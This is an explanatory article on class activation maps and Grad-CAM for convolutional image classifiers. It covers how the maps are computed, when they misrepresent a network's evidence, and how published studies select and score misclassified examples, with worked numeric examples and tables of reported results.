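# What class activation maps reveal when convolutional classifiers are wrong

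## What class activation maps are and what counts as a failure

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap of the regions of an image that raised a neural network's score for one class. The "hen" map of a photograph of a hen is a blurred patch of colour, often over the bird's head. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, a family of image classifiers. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) generalised it to nearly all of them. Researchers in medical imaging and other fields have since used both methods widely to check whether a classifier bases its answers on sensible evidence.

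A class activation map is easy to read when the classifier is right, but harder when it labels a hen as a peacock. There are then two maps to consider, one for each bird. If a map highlights an unexpected region, the network may have used the wrong evidence, or the map may poorly represent what the network did. Telling these possibilities apart requires some understanding of how the map is computed.

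### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, which are small squares of numbers. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies it with the patch underneath at each position, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. A rule called ReLU (for rectified linear unit) then sets negative sums to zero, and pooling layers shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The result is a feature map, which records how strongly one visual pattern is present at each place. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as textures, while some in the last layers respond to whole parts of objects. Zhou and colleagues found units for dog faces and for body fur that mattered to the class "Lakeland terrier".

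The last convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each on a coarse grid. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121, a common network design. Their network turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells each. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value depends on a wider area because the filters overlap.

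The next step is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. Write A_k(u, v) for the value of feature map k at row u and column v, and H and W for the height and width of the grid:

F_k = (1/HW) × Σ A_k(u, v), summed over all u and v

The X-ray is now a list of 1,024 numbers, and all information about location has gone. A final linear layer multiplies each number by a weight w_kc, which expresses how much pattern k counts for class c, and adds a constant b_c called the bias:

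z_c = Σ_k w_kc F_k + b_c

The result z_c is the class score, or logit. To get probabilities, the network usually applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results over all classes, so that the probabilities add up to one. When several labels can be true at once, as with the 14 findings in the X-ray network, the classifier converts each score to a probability separately.

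### The two formulas

Averaging and weighting are both sums, so one can do them in either order. Applying the class weights at every location first and leaving out the averaging gives the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues.

M_c(u, v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u, v)

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1 for some class. At a cell where the activations are 3 and 1, the map value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5; at a cell where they are 0 and 4, it is −4. Positive cells raise the class score and negative cells lower it. The map's average over the grid equals the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling step as a plain sum and set the bias to zero, which changes only the map's scale.

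The weights differ by class, so each class has its own map of the same image. Zhou and colleagues drew the maps of the five highest-scoring classes for a photograph of a domed building. The "dome" map covered the round upper part, and the "palace" map covered the flat lower part. For a misclassified image, the two most important maps are the predicted-class map, computed for the class the network chose, and the true-class map, computed for the reference label.

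The formula requires a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. VGGnet, a popular design of the time, doesn't end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove its final layers and retrain the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet photographs rose from 31.2% to 33.4%.

Grad-CAM avoids the surgery by estimating the weights. It uses the gradient ∂z_c/∂A_k(u, v), which measures how much the class score would change if the activation at one cell rose slightly, and averages that gradient over the grid:

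α_kc = (1/HW) × Σ ∂z_c/∂A_k(u, v), summed over all u and v

L_c(u, v) = max(0, Σ_k α_kc A_k(u, v))

The second line weights the feature maps as before and then sets every negative value to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only regions with a positive influence on the class, and argued that negative regions probably belong to other classes in the picture. Leaving this step out raised their localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, the step also removes evidence against the class from the map, which makes it harder to understand why a class lost.

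CAM and Grad-CAM agree on networks that end in global average pooling. Each cell of a feature map then affects the score equally, by w_kc/HW, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and Grad-CAM is the positive part of the CAM on a different scale. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays and found that, once rescaled, the two matched to within 0.00002, against a peak value of 31.25. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in global average pooling.

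### From grid to picture

Both formulas produce a coarse grid of values, which software turns into the smooth overlay that readers know. For VGG-16, the version of VGGnet that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14 cells. The software enlarges it to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, assigns them colours and lays the result half-transparently over the image.

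Each map is rescaled separately, so its strongest cell always gets the brightest colour, however weak the evidence was. A map for a class with a tiny score can look as vivid as the map for the winning class. Two overlays can therefore be used to compare where the evidence is, but not how much there is. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) gives the common recipe, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. If the CAM still contains negative values, this puts a location with no effect on the score somewhere in the middle of the colour scale.

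### Three things that can go wrong

The simplest failure is a misclassification, in which the predicted class differs from the reference label. But identifying one depends on the label being right. Chapagai and colleagues used some labels that software had extracted from radiology reports, and they suspect that some of their network's false alarms were real findings missing from the labels. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed some of the ImageNet mistakes they examined to ambiguity in the classes.

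A localization failure is a map that misses the labelled object, and it can occur even when the classifier's prediction is correct. *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) describes maps of bird photographs that highlight woodland or sky. *MinMaxCAM* adds two milder forms, in which the map covers only the most distinctive part of the object or spreads over the whole image.

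A map can also misrepresent what the network used. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects the network's computation. Grad-CAM maps can be unfaithful because the method gives each feature map one weight for the whole grid. For example, a feature map might have activation 1 everywhere, while later layers multiply its top half by 2 and ignore its bottom half. The bottom half contributes nothing to the score, but Grad-CAM averages the 2 and the 0 to get a weight of 1, so it colours both halves equally.

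Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether class activation maps highlight regions that a network cannot use. They took a VGG-like classifier and fixed at zero all the weights leading from the lower nine rows of its 14-row grid, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not influence the output. After training, the network classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 71.5% for the same network without the mask. They then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the masked strip. Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip. The L2 norm of the map within the strip, divided by that of the full map, averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. This ratio should have been zero, though a uniform map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM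 did favour the part of the image that could affect the output.

HiResCAM, a variant that Draelos and Carin had proposed to fix this problem, scored zero. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues noticed that its maps were blank over 61% of the image, when only 24% was unable to affect the score. Pixels just above the dead strip can influence the score because overlapping filters carry their information up into the grid rows that still count, but the enlarged map shows those rows higher in the image. So a method can be exact about the grid and still mislead about which pixels matter. The same caution applies to ordinary CAMs, which are enlarged in the same way.

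People often confuse the last two failures, but Draelos and Carin explain clearly why they differ. Suppose a network recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful map will highlight the tracks, so it will overlap poorly with an outline of the train. The fault is in the network, which relies on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the class in the training data without defining it. Overlap with the object therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Their results support this, because on two networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the true objects (29.4% against 28.9% on one, 31.8% against 29.1% on the other), apparently because its maps tend to spread beyond the region the network used.

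A map can also suggest a fault that the classifier doesn't have. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall or the heart for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM, run on the same network and scan, highlighted the lungs. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have looked for a spurious cue that probably did not exist.

### Right answers with bad maps, wrong answers with good ones

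Even if the map is faithful enough to read, both of the first two failures can occur, or only one of them, or neither. Selvaraju and colleagues give an example of each of these four cases. Three of the examples come from two networks they trained to tell doctors from nurses. They trained the first on search-engine pictures in which 93% of the nurses were women, and the second on a more balanced set.

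| | Map well placed | Map misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | The second network labels a nurse correctly, and the map lies on the short sleeves of the uniform. | The first network labels the same nurse correctly, but the map lies on the face. |
| **Prediction wrong** | VGG-16 labels a photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner", yet the maps for dog and cat lie on the right animals. | The first network labels a doctor "nurse", and the map lies on the face and hair. |

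Nobody drew a box around the correct evidence in the doctor and nurse pictures, so calling a map "misplaced" there depends on judging that clothing and equipment indicate the profession and a face does not. The pictures were also hand-picked, so they show that every cell has at least one example, but not how common each case is.

Top-1 localization, which benchmarks commonly report, gives a rough count for the upper right cell. As *Region-CAM* (2025) defines it, it requires both the correct class and a box that overlaps the true one by at least half. VGG-16 with Grad-CAM got the class right on 69.6% of ImageNet validation images and got both right on 43.5%. So on about 26% of all images, the prediction was correct but the box derived from the map was not. Many of those maps may have covered just part of the object, which is a mild failure. Top-1 localization can't provide counts for the lower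 row because it treats every misclassified image as a localization failure, wherever the map lies.

The lower left cell is difficult to apply when the predicted class is absent from the image, because its map then has no correct location. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the dog-and-cat photograph imperceptibly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The well-placed maps were for the dog and the cat, the classes the network had rejected. A map for "airliner" could only be judged by whether it fell on an object that was there or somewhere a real airliner might have been. Chapagai and colleagues applied the second test to X-rays and found that the maps for wrongly reported findings were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct ones.

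### Diagnosing an error and detecting one

A map of a wrong prediction can be used to diagnose the error or to detect it. In error diagnosis, the analyst knows that the prediction is wrong and what the correct label is, and wants an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with ImageNet images that VGG-16 had misclassified, using a sharpened version of Grad-CAM to draw maps for both the correct and the predicted class. In error detection, the analyst has to judge whether a prediction is wrong without knowing the true label. A hospital that runs a classifier on new patients needs detection, or what Chapagai and colleagues call "a signal, available without labels".

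The true-class map can be picked out only in diagnosis, when the correct label is known. In use, software could draw a map for every class the network knows, but the user would have no way to tell which was the true-class map. The dog and cat maps look reassuring because someone who knew what was in the photograph asked for them, whereas a user who did not know would have received the map for "airliner".

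A diagnosis is worthless if it relies on an unfaithful map, one that doesn't describe the network's computation well, however convincing the map looks. Detection can in principle use any measurement of the map that tends to differ between right and wrong predictions, even if the map is unfaithful. But a perfectly faithful map may be useless for detecting errors if the network uses the same kind of evidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

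## What the arithmetic of the map allows it to say about an error

In networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer, an exact equation relates the class activation map to the class score. We can therefore work out some of what the map can show about a wrong prediction before looking at any images.

### The map adds up to the score

If one sums the map formula over every location on the grid, each feature map contributes its weight w_kc times its total, and that total is HW times its mean F_k. The weighted means add up to the class score without its bias, so:

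Σ M_c(u, v) = HW × (z_c − b_c), summed over all u and v

In the X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, the grid has 100 cells. If the score for a finding exceeds its bias by 2, the values in the map for that finding add up to 200. The researchers describe the map as "a spatial rearrangement of the evidence" that the score already summarises.

When a network labels a dog as a cat, the cat map has a larger total than the dog map, leaving the biases aside. These totals give no more information than the class scores about whether the prediction is right.

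That leaves location, which the scores do not contain. Shuffling the cells of the grid in the same way for every feature map would change all the class activation maps but none of the scores. Location is therefore extra information that the final layer did not use. It could still help to judge a prediction if, for example, wrong answers rested on the background more often than right ones. Whether it helps has to be tested on data. Chapagai and colleagues did so with chest X-rays and found that location added very little.

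The bias for a class has no location, so it doesn't appear on any map. If the bias for "cat" is high enough, the network will predict "cat" even when the evidence on the grid favours "dog".

The equation holds only if the score is a fixed weighted sum of the pooled feature maps. VGG-16 instead sends its last feature maps through three fully connected layers separated by ReLUs. The weights in these layers differ from cell to cell, and the ReLUs switch units on or off depending on the image. Grad-CAM's weights then describe how the score would respond to small changes around one image. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a "partial linearization" of the later layers. The resulting map therefore need not add up to the score.

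Researchers have to test whether such a map is faithful to the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which record how much covering each patch of the image changes the score. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation averaged 0.254. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, averaged 0.168, so Grad-CAM did better, but its agreement with the occlusion maps was still weak.

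The equation does not always apply to vision transformers either, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The one Chapagai and colleagues tested has no final pooling step. They also cite earlier work on lung CT scans in which Grad-CAM was less faithful for transformers than for convolutional networks.

### What the finished picture leaves out

Even on a pooling network, the equation applies to the raw map, but most published pictures show a processed one. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so a map with the values 5 and −4 then totals 5 instead of 1.

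Selvaraju and colleagues proposed showing the missing part by reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing the map again. The new map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. On a pooling network, this is the negative half of the same map, so the example would show a 4 in the second cell and nothing in the first.

Rescaling the map to its maximum then discards the amount of evidence. Suppose every weight for "cat" is 1.2 times the corresponding weight for "dog". The two rescaled maps will be identical for every image. But if the biases are zero and the scores are positive, the cat score will be 20% higher, and the network will classify every such image of a dog as a cat. The maps do not show the cause of these errors, because the two classes differ only in magnitude, which rescaling removes.

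### A dog that the network calls a cat

A small example shows how the maps of two classes relate to an error. A classifier has two feature maps, each a 2 by 2 grid, and zero biases. The image shows a dog with its head at the top left, and a striped cushion at the bottom right. Feature map 1 is 4 at the head, feature map 2 is 4 at the cushion, and all other cells are zero. The weights on feature maps 1 and 2 are 1.0 and 0.2 for "dog", and 0.5 and 0.9 for "cat".

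Each feature map has a mean of 1, so the scores are 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 for "dog" and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for "cat". The network predicts "cat", with a probability of 55% if these are the only classes.

| | Head (top left) | Cushion (bottom right) | Total | Total ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog map** | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| **Cat map** | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| **Cat minus dog** | −2.0 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

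The last row is the difference map. Its values add up to four times the cat score's lead, and they show that the cushion put the cat score ahead.

The predicted-class map is harder to interpret. The dog's head raised the score for "dog" more than the score for "cat", but after rescaling it has 56% of the brightness of the cushion, so an analyst might conclude that the network mistook the dog's face for a cat's. Setting the head's activation to zero would lower the cat's score from 1.4 to 0.9 and the dog's from 1.2 to 0.2, raising the probability of "cat" from 55% to 67%. A region can therefore raise the score of the wrong class and still make the error less likely.

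Reversing the gradients doesn't help here, because the cat map has no negative values and the reversed map would be blank. The head counted against "cat" only in comparison with "dog", and a map of one class doesn't show that comparison. Setting the cushion to zero instead would make "dog" win with a probability of 62%, as the difference map suggests.

### The same predictions with a different map

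Another weakness of single-class maps is that they can change when the predicted probabilities don't. If we add 1 to each class's weight for feature map 2, the weights become 1.0 and 1.2 for "dog" and 0.5 and 1.9 for "cat". Both scores rise by 1, to 2.2 and 2.4. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. This is true for every image, because the change raises both scores equally.

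| After the change | Head (top left) | Cushion (bottom right) | Total | Total ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog map** | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| **Cat map** | 2.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| **Cat minus dog** | −2.0 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The peak of the dog map has moved from the dog's head to the cushion. An analyst who looked at the true-class map would say that the first network found the dog and the second missed it. Yet the two networks give the same answer with the same confidence on every possible image, and the difference map is the same for both.

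Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state the general rule in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every class score doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss, but it can give the gradients of the individual scores any form. They wrote about gradients with respect to pixels, but the same algebra applies to feature maps.

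*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. An alteration to the network left its probabilities unchanged, but heatmaps computed from the class scores then highlighted the upper left corner, largely regardless of the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

This manipulation was deliberate, so it doesn't show that ordinary maps are arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of real networks look so orderly when accuracy doesn't require it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would also make training favour the first dog-and-cat network over the second. But the training loss alone doesn't determine where a single-class map peaks, so a misplaced true-class map is weak evidence about the cause of an error.

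The problem is specific to softmax. The X-ray network turns each score into a probability separately, so adding 1 to a score would change its output. The map of a finding on such a network already compares the finding's presence with its absence.

### Maps of a difference

Several methods build the comparison with another class into the map. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the question "Why P?" with "Why P, rather than Q?" and builds on Grad-CAM to answer it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, take the most direct route. They apply Grad-CAM to a difference of two scores, z_c − γ z_d, where d is a class similar to c and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, so the weight of feature map k becomes:

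α_kc − γ α_kd

At γ = 0, this is ordinary Grad-CAM. At γ = 1 on a pooling network, it is the difference map with its negative values removed, up to a change of scale. For the misclassified dog, the "cat" against "dog" map would show only the cushion and the "dog" against "cat" map only the head, so an analyst needs both to see which regions favored each class.

Zhang and colleagues developed the method for classes that are hard to tell apart, such as bird species. In their image of a blue grosbeak, the map for that class is nearly the same as the map for the grandala, another blue bird. The two classes have similar weights because a blue body raises both scores. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two classes, the map highlighted the wings instead, where the colours differ.

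One map has to be subtracted from the other before negative values are removed and the maps are rescaled. Zhang and colleagues subtracted finished maps and got noisy pictures, which they attribute to the removal of negative values. If a cell has the value −1 for "cat" and −5 for "dog", it favours "cat" by 4, but Grad-CAM sets both values to zero and the difference is lost. Rescaling also gives the brightest cell in each map the same value. In the second dog-and-cat network, that cell is the cushion in both maps, so subtracting them gives zero at the place that decided the error.

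To test whether the new maps pick out distinguishing details, Zhang and colleagues covered the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. They used linear classifiers trained on the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The relative drop rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM on a set of 525 bird species, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on a set of car models. The gains are modest, and the measure suits the method. Comparing the target with only the second-ranked class raised the bird figure to 0.198, but they point out that this directly optimises the measure. They found negligible differences on the usual deletion test, which tracks only the target's probability as more pixels are removed.

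The default strength is γ = 0.6, averaged over the three most similar classes. A value below 1 cancels only part of whatever the classes share. For "dog" against "cat" alone, the value at the cushion is 0.8 − 0.6 × 3.6 = −1.36 in the first network and 4.8 − 0.6 × 7.6 = +0.24 in the second. The peak stays on the head in both, so the map is much more stable than the plain dog map, but the sign at the cushion still depends on a change that affects no prediction. γ = 1 is therefore safer for diagnosing an error.

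Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, ask "why is the input classified into this class, but not others?" Their answer includes taking the gradient of the softmax probability p_c instead of the class score. The chain rule gives:

∂p_c/∂A = p_c × (∂z_c/∂A − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂A)

The second term in the bracket is an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Anything the classes share therefore cancels, which is why the altered VGG19's probability-based heatmaps did not change. With two classes, the result is proportional to the difference map, while with a thousand it is mainly a comparison between the target and the most probable other classes.

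The later *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) agrees that the maps are contrastive but questions the evidence that they are better. All the results use class probability as the measure, and the review argues that a method based on the probability will obviously beat one based on the score.

The choice of rival class also changes what the map highlights. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, head or back of one yellow bird, depending on which of three similar species Zhang and colleagues compared it with. The true class is the obvious rival for diagnosing an error, while the runner-up is the best available rival for detecting one.

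A difference map leaves much of an error unexplained. It locates the evidence that favoured "cat" at the cushion, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripes or whether cushions and cats often appeared together in the training data.

### How much the maps of competing classes overlap

Comparing single-class maps by eye might be good enough if they usually looked very different from one another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured the difference in *CASE*. For each image, they drew maps for the network's top two classes, took the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and calculated the share of these pixels that the two maps had in common. They tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, which is a lenient standard because two unrelated selections of 5% would overlap by only about 5%.

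They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet for Grad-CAM, four of its variants and their own method, CASE. A small value means the overlap was reliably below half. A value of 1 is strong evidence that the overlap was above half.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
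| **Grad-CAM** | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| **Grad-CAM++** | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| **LayerCAM** | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score-CAM** | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| **Ablation-CAM** | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| **CASE** | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed on only one of the four networks, and even that result depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used DenseNet's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before pooling, where about 1,050 were active, Grad-CAM's p-value rose to 1. The normalisation layer is the more natural place for a class activation map, because the pooled features that determine the score come from it.

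This insensitivity to the class differs from the fault that the weight-randomization test detects, in which scrambling the network's weights leaves the map unchanged. A map can depend heavily on what the network has learned and still look the same for every class, for instance because a large component shared by all classes dominates it.

CASE removes the shared component by projection. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then subtracts from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as that average. For the misclassified dog, if dog and cat are each treated as the other's only rival, the dog map becomes 2.7 at the head and −1.5 at the cushion, and the cat map becomes −0.6 at the head and 3.1 at the cushion. After negative values are set to zero, no cell is highlighted in both maps.

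CASE removes shared evidence by design, so its success on an overlap test is not surprising. A fairer test is whether the regions it highlights affect the network's prediction. Williamson and colleagues covered the top 5% of pixels and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM. On VGG, it was 0.132 for CASE and 0.133 for Grad-CAM. Neither difference was statistically significant, so CASE made the maps more distinct without making them clearly better or worse at finding influential pixels.

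Because the study left out misclassified images, it doesn't show how much the predicted-class and true-class maps overlap when the network is wrong. But when the true class comes second, an analyst would be comparing the first- and second-choice maps. If these overlap as much as the study found on ResNet, much of the evidence in the predicted-class map will also support the true class.

### When averaging the gradients misplaces the evidence

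A difference map is only as accurate as the values used to compute it. On a pooling network, each cell's value is exactly its contribution to the score. On other networks, the value Grad-CAM gives a cell can differ from its contribution, even in sign, as Draelos and Carin argue in their case for HiResCAM.

Consider a network that skips the pooling step and connects every cell of every feature map directly to the class scores. Each cell now has its own weight:

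z_c = Σ_k Σ w_kc(u, v) A_k(u, v) + b_c

Suppose that a feature map on the 2 by 2 grid has the value 4 at both the head and the cushion, and that the class weights there are +1.0 and −0.5, with zeros elsewhere. The head contributes +4 to the score and the cushion −2. HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each cell, returns these two numbers. Grad-CAM averages the four weights, which gives 0.125. It then assigns 0.5 to both cells, so the cushion looks as important as the head even though it lowered the score.

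Because each feature map has one weight for the whole grid, it can contribute to the result only with its signs unchanged or all reversed. Subtracting one class's map from another's doesn't remove this limitation, because the averaging has already happened in each.

Grad-CAM avoids the problem only at the last convolutional layer of a pooling network, where the gradients it averages are all equal. An analyst who maps an earlier layer of a ResNet to get a sharper picture loses that guarantee.

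HiResCAM is exact for the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without pooling. Its values add up to z_c − b_c, so the sum identity holds for these networks too. Draelos and Carin do not claim this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For sensitive uses, they recommend a network for which the map is provably exact.

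Many medical studies did not have that protection. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) examines the final layers of the networks used in earlier work on lung scans, and the layer each map came from. Several of the networks ended in two or three fully connected layers. One study used a suitable network but applied Grad-CAM at different layers. According to the review, a study of fibrotic lung disease with Inception-ResNet-v2 is safe if its maps came from the last convolutional layer.

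Readers are unlikely to notice the fault by eye. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from a modified ResNet without pooling. Each pair had one Grad-CAM map and one HiResCAM map, and five workers judged it. For 18 of the 20 object classes, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of the judgments favoured Grad-CAM and 26% favoured HiResCAM, although only HiResCAM was exact for this network. If a network labels a dog correctly but relies partly on the cushion, readers may well find the less faithful Grad-CAM map more reassuring.

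## How published studies select and score their examples

The papers that introduced class activation maps show many correct predictions and few wrong ones, although Selvaraju and colleagues listed identifying failures as one purpose of explaining a network. The bigger omission is in the scores, because the usual measures either count every misclassified image as a failure of the map or average its score with those of correctly classified images. Readers therefore can't see whether the maps behave differently when the network is wrong.

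### Misclassified images in four CAM papers

The table below counts the images that four papers identify as misclassified in their text or captions. Two introduced CAM and Grad-CAM, and the other two introduced later variants. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) changed how the gradients are averaged so that the map covers more of an object and picks up several objects of the same class. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) combined feature maps from several layers to make the map sharper. Four papers are too few to show how common any practice is in the field.

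| Paper | Misclassified images | How the researchers chose them | Separate scores for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAM** (Zhou and colleagues) | None | – | No |
| **Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju and colleagues) | Seven: four ordinary ImageNet errors, two doctors labelled "nurse" and one deliberately altered photograph | The four ImageNet errors came from a list of failures, with no stated rule for picking them | No |
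| **Grad-CAM++** (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) | None, but one photograph with a wrong caption | At random, with three other captioned photographs | No |
| **Poly-CAM** (Englebert and colleagues) | Two | From the misclassified images, after ruling out two common kinds of error | No |

VGG-16 misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet validation images, so Selvaraju and colleagues had thousands of errors to choose from. They showed four, and in two of these the correct class was not among the network's top five predictions. They concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Four examples can show that this is sometimes true, but without a selection rule, nobody can tell how often. The same researchers did sample at random for an appendix figure of everyday photographs.

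Englebert and colleagues stated a rule for choosing which errors to show. They left out errors in which the network chose a similar class, such as a Labrador for a golden retriever, and errors in which it named another object in the picture. This makes sense for a demonstration, because both kinds of error are easy to understand without a map. But the two images they printed represent only the remaining errors, and they don't say how many of those there were. They did publish the maps for all 2,000 of their test images, with a tool for browsing them, so a reader could look up the other errors.

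*Grad-CAM++* includes both randomly chosen and favourable examples. Chattopadhyay and colleagues picked four photographs at random to test a captioning network, which is why the wrong caption appeared. They also say they did not handpick their video examples. But their appendix figures for two other classifiers show cases where the method works. According to the captions, Grad-CAM++ "solves the problem of poor class localization" in these images or deals well with repeated objects.

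Some researchers also exclude misclassified images from their experiments. Selvaraju and colleagues asked people to judge from the maps which of two networks was more reliable. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, to separate the quality of the maps from the accuracy of the networks. Williamson and colleagues likewise dropped misclassified images before measuring how much the maps of competing classes overlap.

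Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people which of two maps better described the object in an image, and took the answers as a measure of trust in the network. They used all 250 validation images from the five classes with the highest F1 scores, all above 0.94. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. With 50 images per class, the network can have misclassified at most five in each, or 25 in total, so the study measured trust almost entirely on images the network classified correctly.

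### How localization scores treat an error

Two common scores treat misclassified images differently. Ground-truth-known localization uses the map for the true class, whatever the network predicted, while top-1 localization counts every misclassified image as a miss.

Suppose a network classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and the true-class maps find the object in these numbers of images:

| Prediction | Images | Object found | Share |
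|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 700 | 450 | 64% |
| **Wrong** | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Ground-truth-known localization is 60%, top-1 localization is 45%, and classification accuracy is 70%. Together, these figures imply that the true-class maps find the object in 45 / 70 ≈ 64% of correctly classified images but only (60 − 45) / (100 − 70) = 50% of misclassified ones, a difference that can't be seen from either localization score alone. Neither score evaluates the predicted-class map of a misclassified image, which is the map a user would normally see.

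Published ImageNet results allow a similar calculation, because many papers report both top-1 and top-5 localization. An image counts as a top-5 success if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes and the box for that class overlaps the true box by at least half. The successes that top-5 adds to top-1 are all images that the network misclassified, ranking the true class second to fifth.

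The version of VGGnet that Zhou and colleagues retrained for CAM classified 66.6% of images correctly. It both classified and localized the object correctly in 42.8% of all images, so the map succeeded on 64% of the correct predictions. The true class ranked second to fifth for another 21.2% of images, bringing top-5 classification accuracy to 87.8%. Top-5 localization accuracy was 54.9%, 12.1 points higher than top-1, so the map succeeded on 57% of these additional images.

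The next table repeats this calculation for three of the networks that Zhou and colleagues tested and for Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16, using the error rates that Selvaraju and colleagues reported. The calculation assumes that each paper's classification and localization rates come from the same predictions.

| Method and network | Top-1 localization | Object found when the prediction is right | Object found when the true class ranks second to fifth |
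|---|---|---|---|
| **CAM, GoogLeNet** | 43.6% | 67% | 61% |
| **CAM, VGGnet** | 42.8% | 64% | 57% |
| **CAM, AlexNet** | 32.8% | 67% | 61% |
| **Grad-CAM, VGG-16** | 43.5% | 62% | 52% |

In all four rows, the true-class map locates the object less often on the errors, by 6 to 11 percentage points, but still does so more than half the time. So in many of these errors, the feature maps contained evidence for the right class in roughly the right place, but another class scored higher.

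The calculation leaves out the worst errors, in which the true class was not in the top five. These made up 12.2% of all images for the retrained VGGnet. The calculation also doesn't show that poor localization causes misclassification, because a small or partly hidden object could be harder both to locate and to classify.

The table also shows how much top-1 localization depends on the classifier. AlexNet had the lowest score of the networks Zhou and colleagues compared, but its maps found the object in the same share of correctly classified images as GoogLeNet's. Its low score reflects the 51.1% of images it misclassified. AlexNet's maps may still be somewhat worse, because a weaker classifier probably gets mainly the easier images right.

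Selvaraju and colleagues reported a lower top-1 localization error for Grad-CAM than for CAM, 56.5% against 57.2%. Among correctly classified images, however, Grad-CAM found the object slightly less often. Its lower overall error seems to come from leaving VGG-16 intact, which preserved the network's accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues rightly count that as an advantage of the method, but it doesn't show whether the maps are better.

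Another localization test, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the object. The original version uses the map for the true class, so, like ground-truth-known localization, it ignores the network's prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues changed it to use the maps for the network's top five predicted classes. A map could be rejected if its highest value was below a threshold, and rejecting the map of a class absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an older method, c-MWP.

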